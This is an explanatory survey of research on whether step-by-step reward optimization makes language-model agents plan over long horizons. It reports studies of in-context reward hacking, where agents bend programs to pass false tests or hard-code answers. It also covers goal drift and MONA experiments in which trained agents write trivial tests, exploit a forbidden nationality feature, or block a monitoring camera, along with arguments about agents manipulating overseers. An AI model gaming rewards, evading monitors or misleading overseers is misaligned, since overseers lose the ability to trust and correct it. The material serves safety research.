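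The agent is at a local maximum. No single edit improves the program, even though a much better one is only five edits away. The keep-if-better rule undoes the first of those edits every time. The tilt at β = 1 keeps it about once in 400 attempts, and the agent can then earn an immediate reward of 6 by undoing it.

Testing all five edits together solves the problem, because the score goes from 16 to 20 in one step. But the score improves only if the agent gets all five right. If it gets each one right 20% of the time, one proposal in 3,125 succeeds. At 90% per edit, 59% of proposals succeed. The larger step works well only if the base policy can already carry out the whole change, so the foresight again comes from the model, not the feedback.

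*Failing to Explore* (2026) found that language models got stuck in this way on several search tasks with a limited number of queries. In one task, HillSearch, the model looks for the highest point of a hidden landscape. The model often settled on a local maximum early and spent most of its remaining queries nearby. Simple programs that explore first and then exploit what they find beat the models on every task and at every query budget. The detailed analysis of individual runs used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small and fairly old model, so newer models may get stuck less often.

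#### When the next attempt can fix everything

Some tasks have no such valleys. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COBALT*, study agents that write a complete program at each turn, see one failing test, and write another complete program. The reward at each turn is the share of hidden tests that the program passes. They call this kind of task *one-step recoverable*, because an ideal agent could write the correct program next time whatever it had written before. Choosing action *a* in situation *s* therefore costs the ideal agent only

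$$\max_{a'}R(s,a')-R(s,a)$$

and nothing afterwards. This is the condition under which immediate rewards are enough, since every option leads to an equally good future.

Chen and colleagues followed this argument and trained models only on the reward of the next program. Qwen3 8B's accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, rose from 32.3% to 38.5% after repeated revision. Training used at most three turns, but the trained models kept improving up to the eighth turn.

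For real models, unlike ideal agents, some failures are more useful than others. A failed program that exposes the bug improves the next attempt, while one that crashes for an unrelated reason may not, and the immediate reward does not reflect this difference. The training also helped least where recovery was rare or almost certain. Accuracy rose from 2.1% to 7.9% on problems where fewer than a quarter of the reference model's runs reached a correct program, and from 30.1% to 57.4% where a quarter to a half did. Chen and colleagues accept that one more attempt may not be enough if the agent has misunderstood the problem, lacks information, or has received misleading feedback.

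### When the feedback is wrong

A keep-if-better loop preserves any change that raises the score, including one that exploits a flaw in the scoring. If two of the 20 tests are wrong, a correct program passes 18, and an edit that makes the program produce the wrong outputs those two tests expect can raise the total to 20. The loop keeps that edit just as reliably as it would keep a real repair.

In 2024, researchers including Pan and colleagues and McKee-Reid and colleagues called this kind of behavior *in-context reward hacking*. In ordinary reward hacking, training changes the model's weights to exploit a faulty reward, but here the weights stay fixed and the agent drifts towards exploiting the feedback as it revises its work within a single episode. A developer who checks only the model's first answer would miss this drift.

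Chen and colleagues studied more recent models by giving them programming problems with altered tests. For each of 184 problems, they swapped the outputs of two public tests whose correct outputs differed, so a correct program would fail both. They left the other tests unchanged. The agent could not edit the tests, and at each turn it saw one that its program had failed.

All six models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, became less accurate as they revised. For most, the largest drop came at the first revision. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept getting worse from turn to turn, although it kept improving on the original problems. GPT-5 changed its program to satisfy a false test and often changed it back when a correct test failed.

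Few of these failures looked like deliberate cheating. The agent sometimes hard-coded the false answer, but the most common failure for most models was to reinterpret the problem so that the false test made sense, which accounted for 40% to 70% of the errors. GPT-5 classified the failures, and its labels matched the researchers' own on 47 of 50 examples.

Reinforcement learning made the models better at programming but also more likely to follow bad feedback. The table lists the number of turns in which Chen and colleagues found hacking.

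| Model | Before training | After training | After training with some false tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 8B | 61 | 196 | 119 |
| Qwen3 8B | 229 | 855 | 85 |

Adding false tests to the training data taught the models to keep a correct program when a test was wrong. Over eight revisions, Qwen3's accuracy on the tampered problems rose from 47.7% to 50.5%, while the version trained without false tests fell from 47.0% to 41.4%. Training with false tests also slightly lowered accuracy on LiveCodeBench, apparently because the model had become slower to accept correct feedback on harder problems.

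These results support part of the claim that small local choices can add up to strong optimization. Repeated feedback consistently pushed the models towards passing the tests, with no sign that they were looking far ahead. But when the tests were wrong, this took them further from what the user had asked for.

### How much repair a long task needs

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time has a 0.6% chance of completing 100 steps if it never repairs its errors. If it notices and repairs 90% of them, only 0.5% of steps leave an unrepaired error, and its chance rises to 61%. The table extends the calculation to other repair rates and to a longer task. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that any unrepaired error makes the episode fail.

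| Share of errors repaired | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | practically 0 |
| 50% | 8% | practically 0 |
| 90% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99% | 95% | 61% |

An agent that repairs nine in ten of its errors can work about ten times as long with the same chance of success. Its chance of success still falls as the task grows, so each tenfold increase in length requires it to cut the share of errors it leaves unrepaired by a factor of ten to keep the same chance of success.

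Repairs also take time, during which something irreversible can happen. In the coding loop with 20 failing tests, suppose that 1% of edits do damage that the agent can't undo, such as deleting the only copy of a data file. An agent that keeps only improvements passes all 20 tests before any such accident in 37% of episodes. The agent with the mild tilt needs more edits to get there, so it has more chances to do permanent damage and succeeds in only about 9%. A mild tilt is enough to overcome errors that the agent can reverse, but when some errors are irreversible, the agent also has to finish quickly.

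How often real agents recover from errors is harder to establish. In Wang and colleagues' knowledge-graph experiments, the single-step agent recovered from only 5.4% of its first errors. Research agents that search and read many documents seem to tolerate errors better. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports at least one error in 97.3% of failed runs, but also in 36.9% of successful ones. Some of those successful agents must have corrected their mistakes, but 36.9% isn't a repair rate because others may have made mistakes that didn't affect the answer.

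Web agents can fail by acting before they have enough information. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) matched successful and failed runs of the same task at the last situation they shared, then compared what each agent did next. For most agents, the first wrong move was usually to open the wrong item's page. Some agents also committed to a final choice before gathering evidence that successful runs had collected, like the ticket agent that pays before checking the calendar. Such agents act before feedback from the environment can correct them.

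### Do errors breed more errors?

The table assumes that an agent is as reliable at step 100 as at step 1. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tests this assumption with a task that needs no planning. The model receives a list of common words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn it gets one word, looks up its number and adds that number to a running total, without being told when the total is wrong.

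Almost all the models got the first turn right nearly every time. But Qwen3-32B, the best model that answered without written reasoning, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on.

Long transcripts are hard for models to use, and that alone could explain the decline. To test whether earlier errors also matter, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the transcript to contain a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the transcript contained, the more likely the model was to make another. They call this *self-conditioning* and suggest that it comes from training models to continue a text in the most likely way, since a text full of errors probably continues with more of them. Larger models handled long transcripts better, but their own earlier errors still made them less accurate.

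Written reasoning removed the effect. Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to think before answering were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever their earlier answers had been. The researchers suggest that the training may have made the models aim for correct answers instead of likely continuations, or that the models may have worked out each turn afresh because the transcript no longer included their earlier reasoning. Removing old turns from the transcript also helped models that did not use written reasoning, which gives the second explanation some support.

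Sinha and colleagues then measured how many additions a model could carry out in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Very small differences in reliability can produce such large gaps. If each step succeeds independently with probability p and no error is repaired, the number of steps at which success falls to a chosen level s is

$$H_s=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

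By this formula, GPT-5's result implies about one error in 9,800 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet's about one in 1,900, or per-step reliability of 99.99% and 99.95%. A model can also add the numbers in groups, so the step count overstates how long a chain of dependent steps it can follow. The researchers consider success on their task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

#### Drifting from the assigned goal

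An agent can carry out every step correctly and still end up pursuing a different goal. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Arike, Donoway and colleagues had four models from 2024 manage a simulated stock portfolio. The instructions set a goal, such as minimizing the portfolio companies' carbon emissions. In one experiment, the agent then received emails and news articles that urged it to favor profit but never told it to change its goal. In another, the agent first had to pursue profit for up to 64 trading quarters as a means to its main goal, and then switch back.

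The drift score compares how much of its budget each agent invested in line with its goal against what the same model did when left undisturbed. Scores range from 0 (no drift) to 1. When the goal was plainly worded and the only pressure came from messages, agents told to minimize emissions reached scores of 0.25 to 0.37, and agents told to maximize profit reached 0.51 to 0.93. Instructions stressing that the goal was the only one greatly reduced drift.

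Such instructions weren't enough when the agent had to switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, but in the hardest setting it often failed to sell those it already held, and its drift score for this inaction was 0.72.

An agent's past is stored in both its transcript and its environment, and this experiment can separate the two. When Arike and colleagues emptied the transcript but left the portfolio unchanged, drift no longer increased with the length of the profit phase. The increase therefore came from the record of the agent's own behavior, not from the state of its environment. Filling the transcript with a single repeated word caused little drift, so length alone didn't explain it. The researchers think the models were mostly imitating the pattern of their earlier actions, although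 they describe some of the evidence for this as only suggestive.

This kind of goal drift is a particular problem for long plans, which often require an agent to pursue a subgoal for a while and then stop. But these models are two years old, and the best of them already showed little drift over about 90,000 tokens.

### Searching and remembering

Feedback helps an agent only if the agent goes where it can get it. In *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) placed 13 models in grid worlds where each agent had to find hidden subtasks and complete them in a required order. An agent could see which moves were possible from its current square but had to visit other squares to learn what they held. The subtasks had arbitrary names, so general knowledge didn't help.

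The researchers counted an action as an error only if no reasonable strategy would produce it, such as walking around a loop of squares the agent had already visited. They called it an exploration error if the agent needed to find something new and an exploitation error if it needed to use something it had already found. Across the models, the logarithm of the exploration error rate accounted for 95% of the variation in success, while the figure for exploitation errors was below 1%. The task itself creates part of this gap, because an agent that never finds a subtask can't mishandle it. The best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded every time.

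When a program outside the model listed the squares, subtasks and requirements that the agent had already discovered, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 63.0% to 92.6% and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's from 51.9% to 88.9%. Successful runs also took almost 30% fewer steps. The list contained only information the agent had already seen. This is good evidence that an environment can store an agent's progress, at least when someone arranges the information in a usable form.

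Training an agent to complete tasks does not necessarily teach it to explore. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) compared agents trained by reinforcement learning only to complete tasks with agents that also learned to explore their surroundings. The agents trained only on tasks repeated earlier actions 63.4% of the time, compared with 24.9% for those that also learned to explore. They also coped much less well when the researchers altered the environment.

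### Do long runs fail consistently or at random?

If errors accumulate as noise, an agent should fail differently each time it tries a long task. If the agent is pursuing a wrong goal, it should fail in much the same way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this contrast into a measurement. They ran a model many times on the same task and split its error into two parts:

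$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much its results differ from one another. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance.

For coding tasks, the result of each run is a list of the unit tests that the agent's program passed. If the program passes a given test with probability p, the average error on that test is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p), so error-incoherence, the variance's share of the error, equals p. Rare failures therefore count as incoherent almost by definition. A test that fails in only 1% of runs scores 0.99, while one that fails in every run scores 0.

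Hägele and colleagues measured Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI risk. Error-incoherence increased with the amount of reasoning or the number of actions. This could be because harder tasks take longer, so the researchers also split each task's runs into a shorter and a longer half. The longer runs were still more incoherent, although their average scores were about the same. On the coding tasks, this means the failures in longer runs were less concentrated on tests that the agent always failed.

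Larger models did not consistently behave more coherently. Within the Qwen3 family, error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions, but on the hardest ones it stayed the same or rose, and those results were quite noisy. The researchers conclude that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

That forecast goes further than the measurements can support. High variance between runs doesn't show that the agent behaves aimlessly within each run. A ticket agent might look for the fastest train throughout one run and the cheapest throughout another. A consistent error can also matter more than its share suggests. The false tests used by Chen and colleagues pushed every model in the same wrong direction, and a developer can't remove such an error by running the agent several times and taking the most common answer.

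The result is still a reason to doubt that an agent acting one step at a time will automatically optimize more strongly over a longer run. Outcomes vary more when noise accumulates without correction, but repeated steering by a reliable score reduces that variation. The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, and many newer agents have better tools for checking and repairing their results.

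### What measured task horizons can show

Real agents now complete tasks long enough to rule out the most pessimistic forecasts about accumulating errors. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures an agent's *50% time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the agent completes half the time. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at "at least 16 hours". This is only a lower bound because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks.

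No later METR measurement seems to exist. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which is based on METR's data file as accessed on October 6, 2026, dates the last logged update to May 8. It also lists the 80% horizons, the task lengths at which agents succeed four times out of five.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
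| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |

If agents failed at a constant rate per hour of human work and never recovered, the formula of Sinha and colleagues would put the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon at ln 0.5 / ln 0.8, or 3.1. The actual ratios are higher, so success falls more slowly with task length than this model predicts. Agents repairing their errors could explain the difference, but so could variation in difficulty between tasks. If some long tasks are easy and some short ones are hard, success will decline gradually even without repair. The estimates are also imprecise, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 60.6 hours for the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6.

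The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. When METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks in January, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131.

The forum post *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, has a 50% time horizon of about 15 to 40 minutes when it has to answer without chain-of-thought. The estimate is rough because the model came close to the maximum score on the post's tasks. Those tasks also differ from METR's, so the gap between 40 minutes and 16 hours doesn't measure how much written reasoning and feedback contribute.

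Task horizons also measure how long a task takes a person, not how many steps the agent takes. If a task takes a person a day, an agent might complete it with 30 long commands or 3,000 short ones, which would be very different tests of whether errors accumulate. A successful run also doesn't show whether the agent planned ahead, relied on habits from training, or tried things until the tests passed.

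These agents write one token and choose one action at a time, so their long runs show that step-by-step choice is compatible with pursuing distant goals, but not that tilting toward immediate reward produces that pursuit. As Sinha and colleagues note, developers now train language models with rewards for success, and this training can build foresight into the base policy before anyone tilts it. To find out what the tilt contributes, a researcher would have to compare the same model's horizon with and without a score that counts only immediate reward, keeping its tools and feedback the same.

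## Does training on short-sighted rewards keep an agent from learning long plans?

Outcome-based training can teach an agent foresight, so a developer who wants to limit foresight might start by changing how the agent is trained. If later results never change the probability of earlier actions, training can't reinforce an action for what it makes possible later.

Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a training method from Google DeepMind, leaves later results out of each step's reward in this way and relies on an overseer for foresight.

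### How MONA gives credit for an action

For each action, the agent receives an immediate reward r^I and an approval reward r^A, which is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's future prospects. The overseer can be a person, a hand-written rule or another model. Training aims for the action with the highest sum:

$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_a\big[r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a)\big]$$

Suppose the ticket agent earns 1 for going to payment and 0 for opening the calendar. The overseer knows that a ticket for the wrong day is useless, so she adds an approval score of 5 for opening the calendar and 0 for paying early. Opening the calendar now earns 5 and paying earns 1, so training makes the agent more likely to check the date. If the agent later buys an invalid ticket, that result doesn't change how likely it is to open the calendar next time.

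In their experiments with neural networks, Farquhar and colleagues collect complete runs, cut them into single steps, and train on each step as though it were a whole episode. They designed MONA to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps, none of which is enough by itself. Ordinary training reinforces the first step because of the reward that comes later. Under MONA, only that step's own reward or approval can reinforce it. The overseer doesn't need to recognize the whole strategy, as long as the first step doesn't look especially useful.

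#### What the agent has an incentive to control

Farquhar and colleagues prove that when a MONA agent chooses an action, it has an incentive to control the state that the action immediately affects and the reward and approval for that action, but not any later state or reward. An agent under ordinary training also has an incentive to control the later states and rewards.

The proof uses a diagram with an arrow for each causal influence. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to a reward used to train that action. In ordinary training, the action affects the present state, which affects later states and therefore later rewards. MONA doesn't use later rewards to train the action, so no path through a later state leads to a reward used in training it.

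Under the theorem, the agent still has an incentive to influence the approval it receives now, for example by persuading a human overseer that a bad action is good. The theorem also describes only what training rewards, so it can't rule out that a model has acquired other aims elsewhere.

### Three tests

All the main comparisons with language models used the same rewards for MONA and ordinary training, to isolate the effect of short-sighted credit. The two methods differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

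#### Writing tests and then code

In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash worked on a programming problem in two steps. It first wrote ten tests. A separate copy of the model graded whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem well. The agent then wrote a program and earned a reward for the share of its own tests that the program passed, with a penalty for long code.

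The grade for the tests had a weight of only 0.1, while the share of tests passed could add a full point. Ordinary training therefore gave the agent a strong incentive to write easy tests. After about 500 training steps, it often wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, each test used a list already in order, and the agent's program returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list.

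Across ten random seeds, ordinary training got a higher measured reward, but MONA did better on high-quality tests that the agents had not written. The length penalty probably made the difference larger, since a program that solves nothing can be very short. The researchers also prompted the model to be a "bad programmer", because it already solved such problems too well for training to improve it. They think this prompt subtly affected what the model explored.

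#### Loan decisions

The second experiment also had two steps. The agent rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application after reading only the rewrite. A monitor penalized references to nationality in the rewrite.

The researchers generated the applications so that the reward labels always matched the applicant's nationality. The permitted clue, whether income exceeded expenses, matched 70% of the labels. A decision received a reward of 1 if it matched the label and −1 if it didn't, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

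Over five seeds, the MONA agent scored close to this limit and the ordinarily trained agent exceeded it. Changing only the nationality in each application greatly reduced the ordinary agent's score but did not affect the MONA agent's, so the ordinary agent was still using the forbidden feature.

The monitor had little effect on these results. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of its penalty, and the outcome was qualitatively the same. The loan experiment is therefore clearer evidence for the effect of cutting off later rewards than for the value of an overseer's approval.

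#### Blocking a camera

The third experiment used a small grid in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. The agent earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each step. The developer wants the agent to deliver only one box, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then put both boxes in the hole, which earns nearly twice as much.

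Here the researchers could vary the *optimization horizon*, the number of steps whose rewards count when the agent chooses an action. A horizon of 1 is MONA, and a horizon of 50, the full episode, is ordinary reinforcement learning. For approval, they used the exact value of each state to an agent that behaves as intended. With a horizon of 1, the agent delivered one box and stopped. As the horizon grew, the agent became more likely to block the camera. When blocking the camera took more boxes, the agent learned to do it only at longer horizons.

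The researchers also started with a neural network that always blocked the camera, and after training with MONA, it delivered one box instead. This is good evidence that MONA changes what training rewards, since it can't have worked only by keeping the agent from discovering the camera trick.

A shorter horizon does not always make an agent safer or less successful. In a small counterexample, an agent that counts only the next reward happens to take the better path and earns 91, while one that counts the next two rewards takes the other path and ends with −91. A short-sighted agent could also take the first step of a harmful strategy because that step is rewarding for some other reason. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such accidents are much less dangerous than deliberate optimization for the harmful result.

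All three environments contain a known exploit that ordinary training can find. In a fourth environment, two agents competed in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents sometimes tried this but always returned to competitive bidding, as they did under MONA, so there was no difference to measure. The three successful tests show that MONA can prevent multi-step reward hacking, but not how often ordinary training would cause it.

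### Where the approval comes from

If approval supplies the foresight, its quality should affect how well the agent performs. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the gridworld by adding random noise to the approval. As the noise increased, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, there was some horizon at which it performed well without blocking the camera. With very noisy approval, however, a short-sighted agent blocked the camera more often than one with no approval. The researchers could also choose the horizon after seeing the results, whereas a developer who doesn't know how many steps an exploit takes would have to guess.

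One way to get better approval is to simulate what happens next. In the loan task, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model finish each application and used the reward for the copy's decision as the approval for the first step. Nationality again influenced the agent's decisions, even though training still ignored later rewards. The agent could no longer benefit from coordinating with its own later choices, but it could benefit from influencing the fixed copy's choices.

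Approval therefore protects against multi-step exploits only to the extent that it doesn't depend on results. Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to set approval. An overseer who asks "would this action help me finish the task?" gives the safest approval, but the agent can learn only strategies that the overseer could carry out. An overseer who estimates how useful the action will be to the agent lets it learn more strategies, since people can often judge a plan they couldn't have produced. The experiments with language models used this second kind of approval. At the other extreme, an overseer who waits for the real outcome and calculates approval from it recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

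Even relying on predictions can reintroduce an exploit. Suppose the overseer uses a prediction market to estimate how much reward a loan application will eventually earn. Traders who notice that the agent is using nationality may correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would then unknowingly approve the exploit.

#### Learning the approval from data

The gridworld's ideal approval required the researchers to know the right behaviour in every state. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced it with two learned classifiers. One estimated the chance that an action would lead to the intended behaviour, and the other estimated the chance that it would lead to hacking. The approval was the first estimate minus the second.

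| | Ordinary training | MONA, ideal approval | MONA, best learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes with reward hacking | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Episodes with intended behaviour | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Training steps | about 1 million | about 1 million | 1,536 |

The first two columns use data released by the original researchers, so they confirm the published figures but don't independently replicate them. The last column is mostly a warning about weak training, because an agent that fails almost nine times out of ten has little opportunity to hack. Heath accepts that the learned approval may have been too poor to teach the agent anything coherent. Most of the new experiments used a single random seed. Longer training could make the agent more capable, bring the hacking back, or both.

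### What an agent loses under MONA

Farquhar and colleagues give two theoretical results about MONA's performance. If the approval equals the future value of acting optimally, MONA finds an optimal policy. If the approval equals the future value of acting like some expert, MONA does at least as well as the expert, because it improves on the expert's choice at every step.

The gap between these results can be large. If the expert behaves like the base policy in the left/right example and approval is based on the expert's average results, the MONA agent goes left and gets a guaranteed reward of 0.1. That is more than the expert's average of 0.075, but far less than the reward of 1 that ordinary training could find.

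The real-world example is AlphaGo's move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which leading players first took for a mistake and recognized as strong only after the game. An overseer would not have approved of the move in advance, so MONA probably would not have taught it. Farquhar and colleagues consider this loss acceptable only when a strategy nobody understands might also be harmful. They don't recommend MONA for present systems, because developers can still detect and correct most reward hacking in other ways.

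MONA also doesn't prevent single-step exploits. In the coding task, the agent could still write a program that checks for each expected input and returns the stored answer. Smaller steps make such exploits easier for an overseer to spot, but each step then accomplishes less, and more of the foresight has to come from the overseer's approval. Developers have to choose steps small enough to evaluate and, for a very capable agent, too small for any one to do unacceptable damage.

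### Objections to myopic training

Five years before MONA, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that myopic training would make agents much harder to train without a clear benefit to safety. A developer can train a Go program on results with only a rule for deciding who won. Myopic training needs an overseer to judge each move before its effects appear, and the overseer may have to understand the game better than the program does. Ordinary training also lets a developer wait when it isn't clear whether an action, such as sending an email, was a good idea. The developer can give a reward of 0 at first and reward the agent later if a helpful reply arrives. Myopic training doesn't use that later reward to reinforce the decision to send the email.

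Defenders reply that somebody has to predict an action's effects when they take decades to appear, and that an overseer is safer in this role than an agent whose aims the developer can't yet trust. Other AI systems could help the overseer remain more capable than the agent. The overseer could also wait until the end of an episode before approving the agent's actions. But Ngo objects that this restores the agent's incentive to mislead the overseer over several steps, and the loan experiment with simulated outcomes supports his objection.

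His argument about manipulation is more fundamental. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and an overseer approves each paragraph based on how good the finished book is likely to be. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest. If the agent plans to include propaganda, a detailed enough prediction will contain it and may sway the overseer. A prediction too vague to do this may also be too vague for the overseer to reward good plans that depend on details, such as which bolts a rocket will need months later.

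The answer depends on how overseers judge actions. Defenders of myopic training point out that people often approve or disapprove by habit and rule without working out the consequences. They also expect errors in approval to do less damage than errors in a final reward. A slightly wrong final reward can make a harmful strategy earn the most reward, whereas under myopic training the overseer would have to approve of the steps that carry it out. Ngo answers that an overseer can't train a highly capable agent without tracking consequences, and would then make the same errors. MONA's experiments don't settle this, since none tests an overseer whose predictions the agent could use to manipulate the overseer.

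Ngo also doubted that agents would stumble on ways to tamper with their rewards. If they don't, protecting against tampering during training is less valuable. In the gridworld, agents given ordinary training did discover tampering by trial and error. But blocking a camera takes only a few moves on a board of 16 squares, and a real training system would presumably be much harder to tamper with.

### Can an agent plan if training never rewards the future?

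The objection that most concerns language agents is that myopic training doesn't prevent an agent from thinking ahead. Ngo supports it with an equivalence. For any approval function M, the reward

$$R(s,a)=M(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}M(s',a')$$

makes the same actions optimal under ordinary training, where s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor.

In the quick/prepare example, suppose the overseer gives 1 for "quick", 3 for "prepare", 3 for "finish" and 0 for "idle". A myopic agent prepares and then finishes. With γ = 1, the formula gives rewards of 1 for "quick", 3 − 3 = 0 for "prepare", 3 for "finish" and 0 for "idle". These are the original rewards, and an ordinary agent given them would also prepare and then finish. In both cases, the agent benefits from working out that preparing makes the 3 for finishing available. If approval rewards good plans, an agent can earn it by learning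 to make them.

Despite the equivalence, the two kinds of training had different effects in the coding and loan experiments when they used the same rewards. For ordinary training to match MONA, the developer would have to subtract the best approval available after each action from that action's reward, as the formula does. This removes the benefit of setting up later rewards, much as a local normalizer does in immediate-reward tilting. We also can't tell whether an agent is dangerous from the existence of an equivalent reward, because every policy is optimal for some reward.

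In Wu and colleagues' summing task, myopic training removed early calculations that were useful only for later tokens. But myopic training can still reinforce a plan if it helps the agent choose an action that the overseer will approve of now. Farquhar and colleagues also accept that a model may pursue exploits because of a "character" it acquired in other training.

Training on short episodes doesn't necessarily keep a model from developing long-term goals. Carlsmith thinks that when such training aims to produce long-term optimization, it makes a model more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the episode, as does training on long episodes. His example of the short-episode kind is an AI that proposes one step at a time towards making a billion dollars.

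### Training dialogue models beyond the next turn

Dialogue raises the same question at a smaller scale. A model can learn from how good each reply looks on its own or from how well the whole conversation turns out. *CollabLLM* (2025) describes a method of the second kind. It simulates how a conversation might continue after a reply, scores the complete conversations against the user's goal, and uses the result as the reward for that reply. The method therefore trains one turn at a time on a reward that accounts for later turns.

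*Regressing the Relative Future* (2024) presents another method, called REFUEL. At a randomly chosen turn, the model writes two alternative replies, y and y′, and continues each conversation to its end. A reward model scores both finished conversations. REFUEL then adjusts the model to bring the two sides of this equation as close together as possible:

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\ln\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y)}-\ln\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(y')}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y')}\right)\approx r-r'$$

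Here r and r′ are the final scores, and η sets the size of the update. Because this is a least-squares fit, the model learns the average difference over many simulated endings. An exact fit multiplies the odds of y over y′ by exp(η × average difference). One round of REFUEL is therefore a tilt with β = 1/η, where the score is the average future reward under the current model.

Suppose a user asks for help with a wedding trip, and the model is equally likely to suggest an itinerary at once or to ask for the date. As a single reply, the itinerary scores 0.7 and the question scores 0.4. But conversations that begin with the itinerary end with an average score of 0.5, compared with 0.8 for those that begin with the question. With η = 5, training on the next turn lowers the probability of asking from 50% to 18%, while training on the whole conversation raises it to 82%.

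REFUEL also addresses a mismatch between the training data and how the model is used. Many training sets contain conversations that another model helped to write, and a developer may train the model only on the last reply in each. In use, the model continues from its own earlier replies, which can lead to situations that weren't covered in training. REFUEL avoids this by having the current model write all the turns.

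Both methods rely on simulated outcomes for foresight, and basing approval on such outcomes brought reward hacking back in the loan task. If a simulated user is easy to please or mislead, a reply could earn credit for steering the conversation toward pleasing or misleading that user. MONA excludes feedback from outcomes for safety, although this feedback helps these models learn to ask useful questions.

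The number of turns in training can also matter when an agent has to learn from repeated experience. *From Player to Master* (2026) trained models to maintain an agent's memory as it played a series of games. Models trained on runs of five turns had consistently higher cumulative performance than models trained on runs of two. The gap appeared after the first few exploratory games and then grew. The researchers suggest that longer runs taught the models to keep useful hypotheses and revise them when new evidence contradicted them.

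### When a shorter horizon makes training work better

Longer training episodes also make it harder to tell which actions deserve credit for the result. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) explains that a correct action can receive very different final rewards in different runs, because any later mistake can turn success into failure. This variation can grow exponentially with the length of the task.

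If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and can't repair its errors, a developer would need, on average, about 160 runs with the right first step to see one success in a 100-step task, compared with fewer than two in a 10-step task. An overseer who approved of that first step could reward it the first time the agent took it.

*On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of task length by making tasks longer without making the reasoning at each step harder. The extra length alone made training unstable. Models trained with a reduced horizon also generalized better to longer versions of the tasks, an effect called horizon generalization. A developer who wants a long-running agent may therefore do better to start with short tasks.

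Shortening a task doesn't make its reward short-sighted. An agent can still learn the first move of a five-step task from what happens at the fifth step, which MONA would prevent. These results therefore support limiting how many decisions lie between an action and its result, but they don't show that developers should ignore the result.

Skills learned on short tasks do not always carry over to long ones. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), a small Qwen3 model learned from examples to complete four-step tasks perfectly, but it completed 25% of eight-step tasks and no 16-step tasks. Even when researchers supplied the correct earlier actions, the model chose correctly 68.8% of the time after the fourth step of the eight-step tasks. Four independent choices at that accuracy would all be right 22% of the time, so the unfamiliar second half accounts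 for most of the failures. The model learned by copying correct actions instead of from rewards, which may be partly why it generalized less well than Kim and colleagues' models.

The best horizon also varies between tasks. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) reports that a long fixed horizon helped Qwen2.5 models on AppWorld, where tasks can involve several applications. On BFCL, a benchmark for calling software functions, the same setting hurt performance and made training unstable. The paper's method, which varies the horizon, performed best on both benchmarks.

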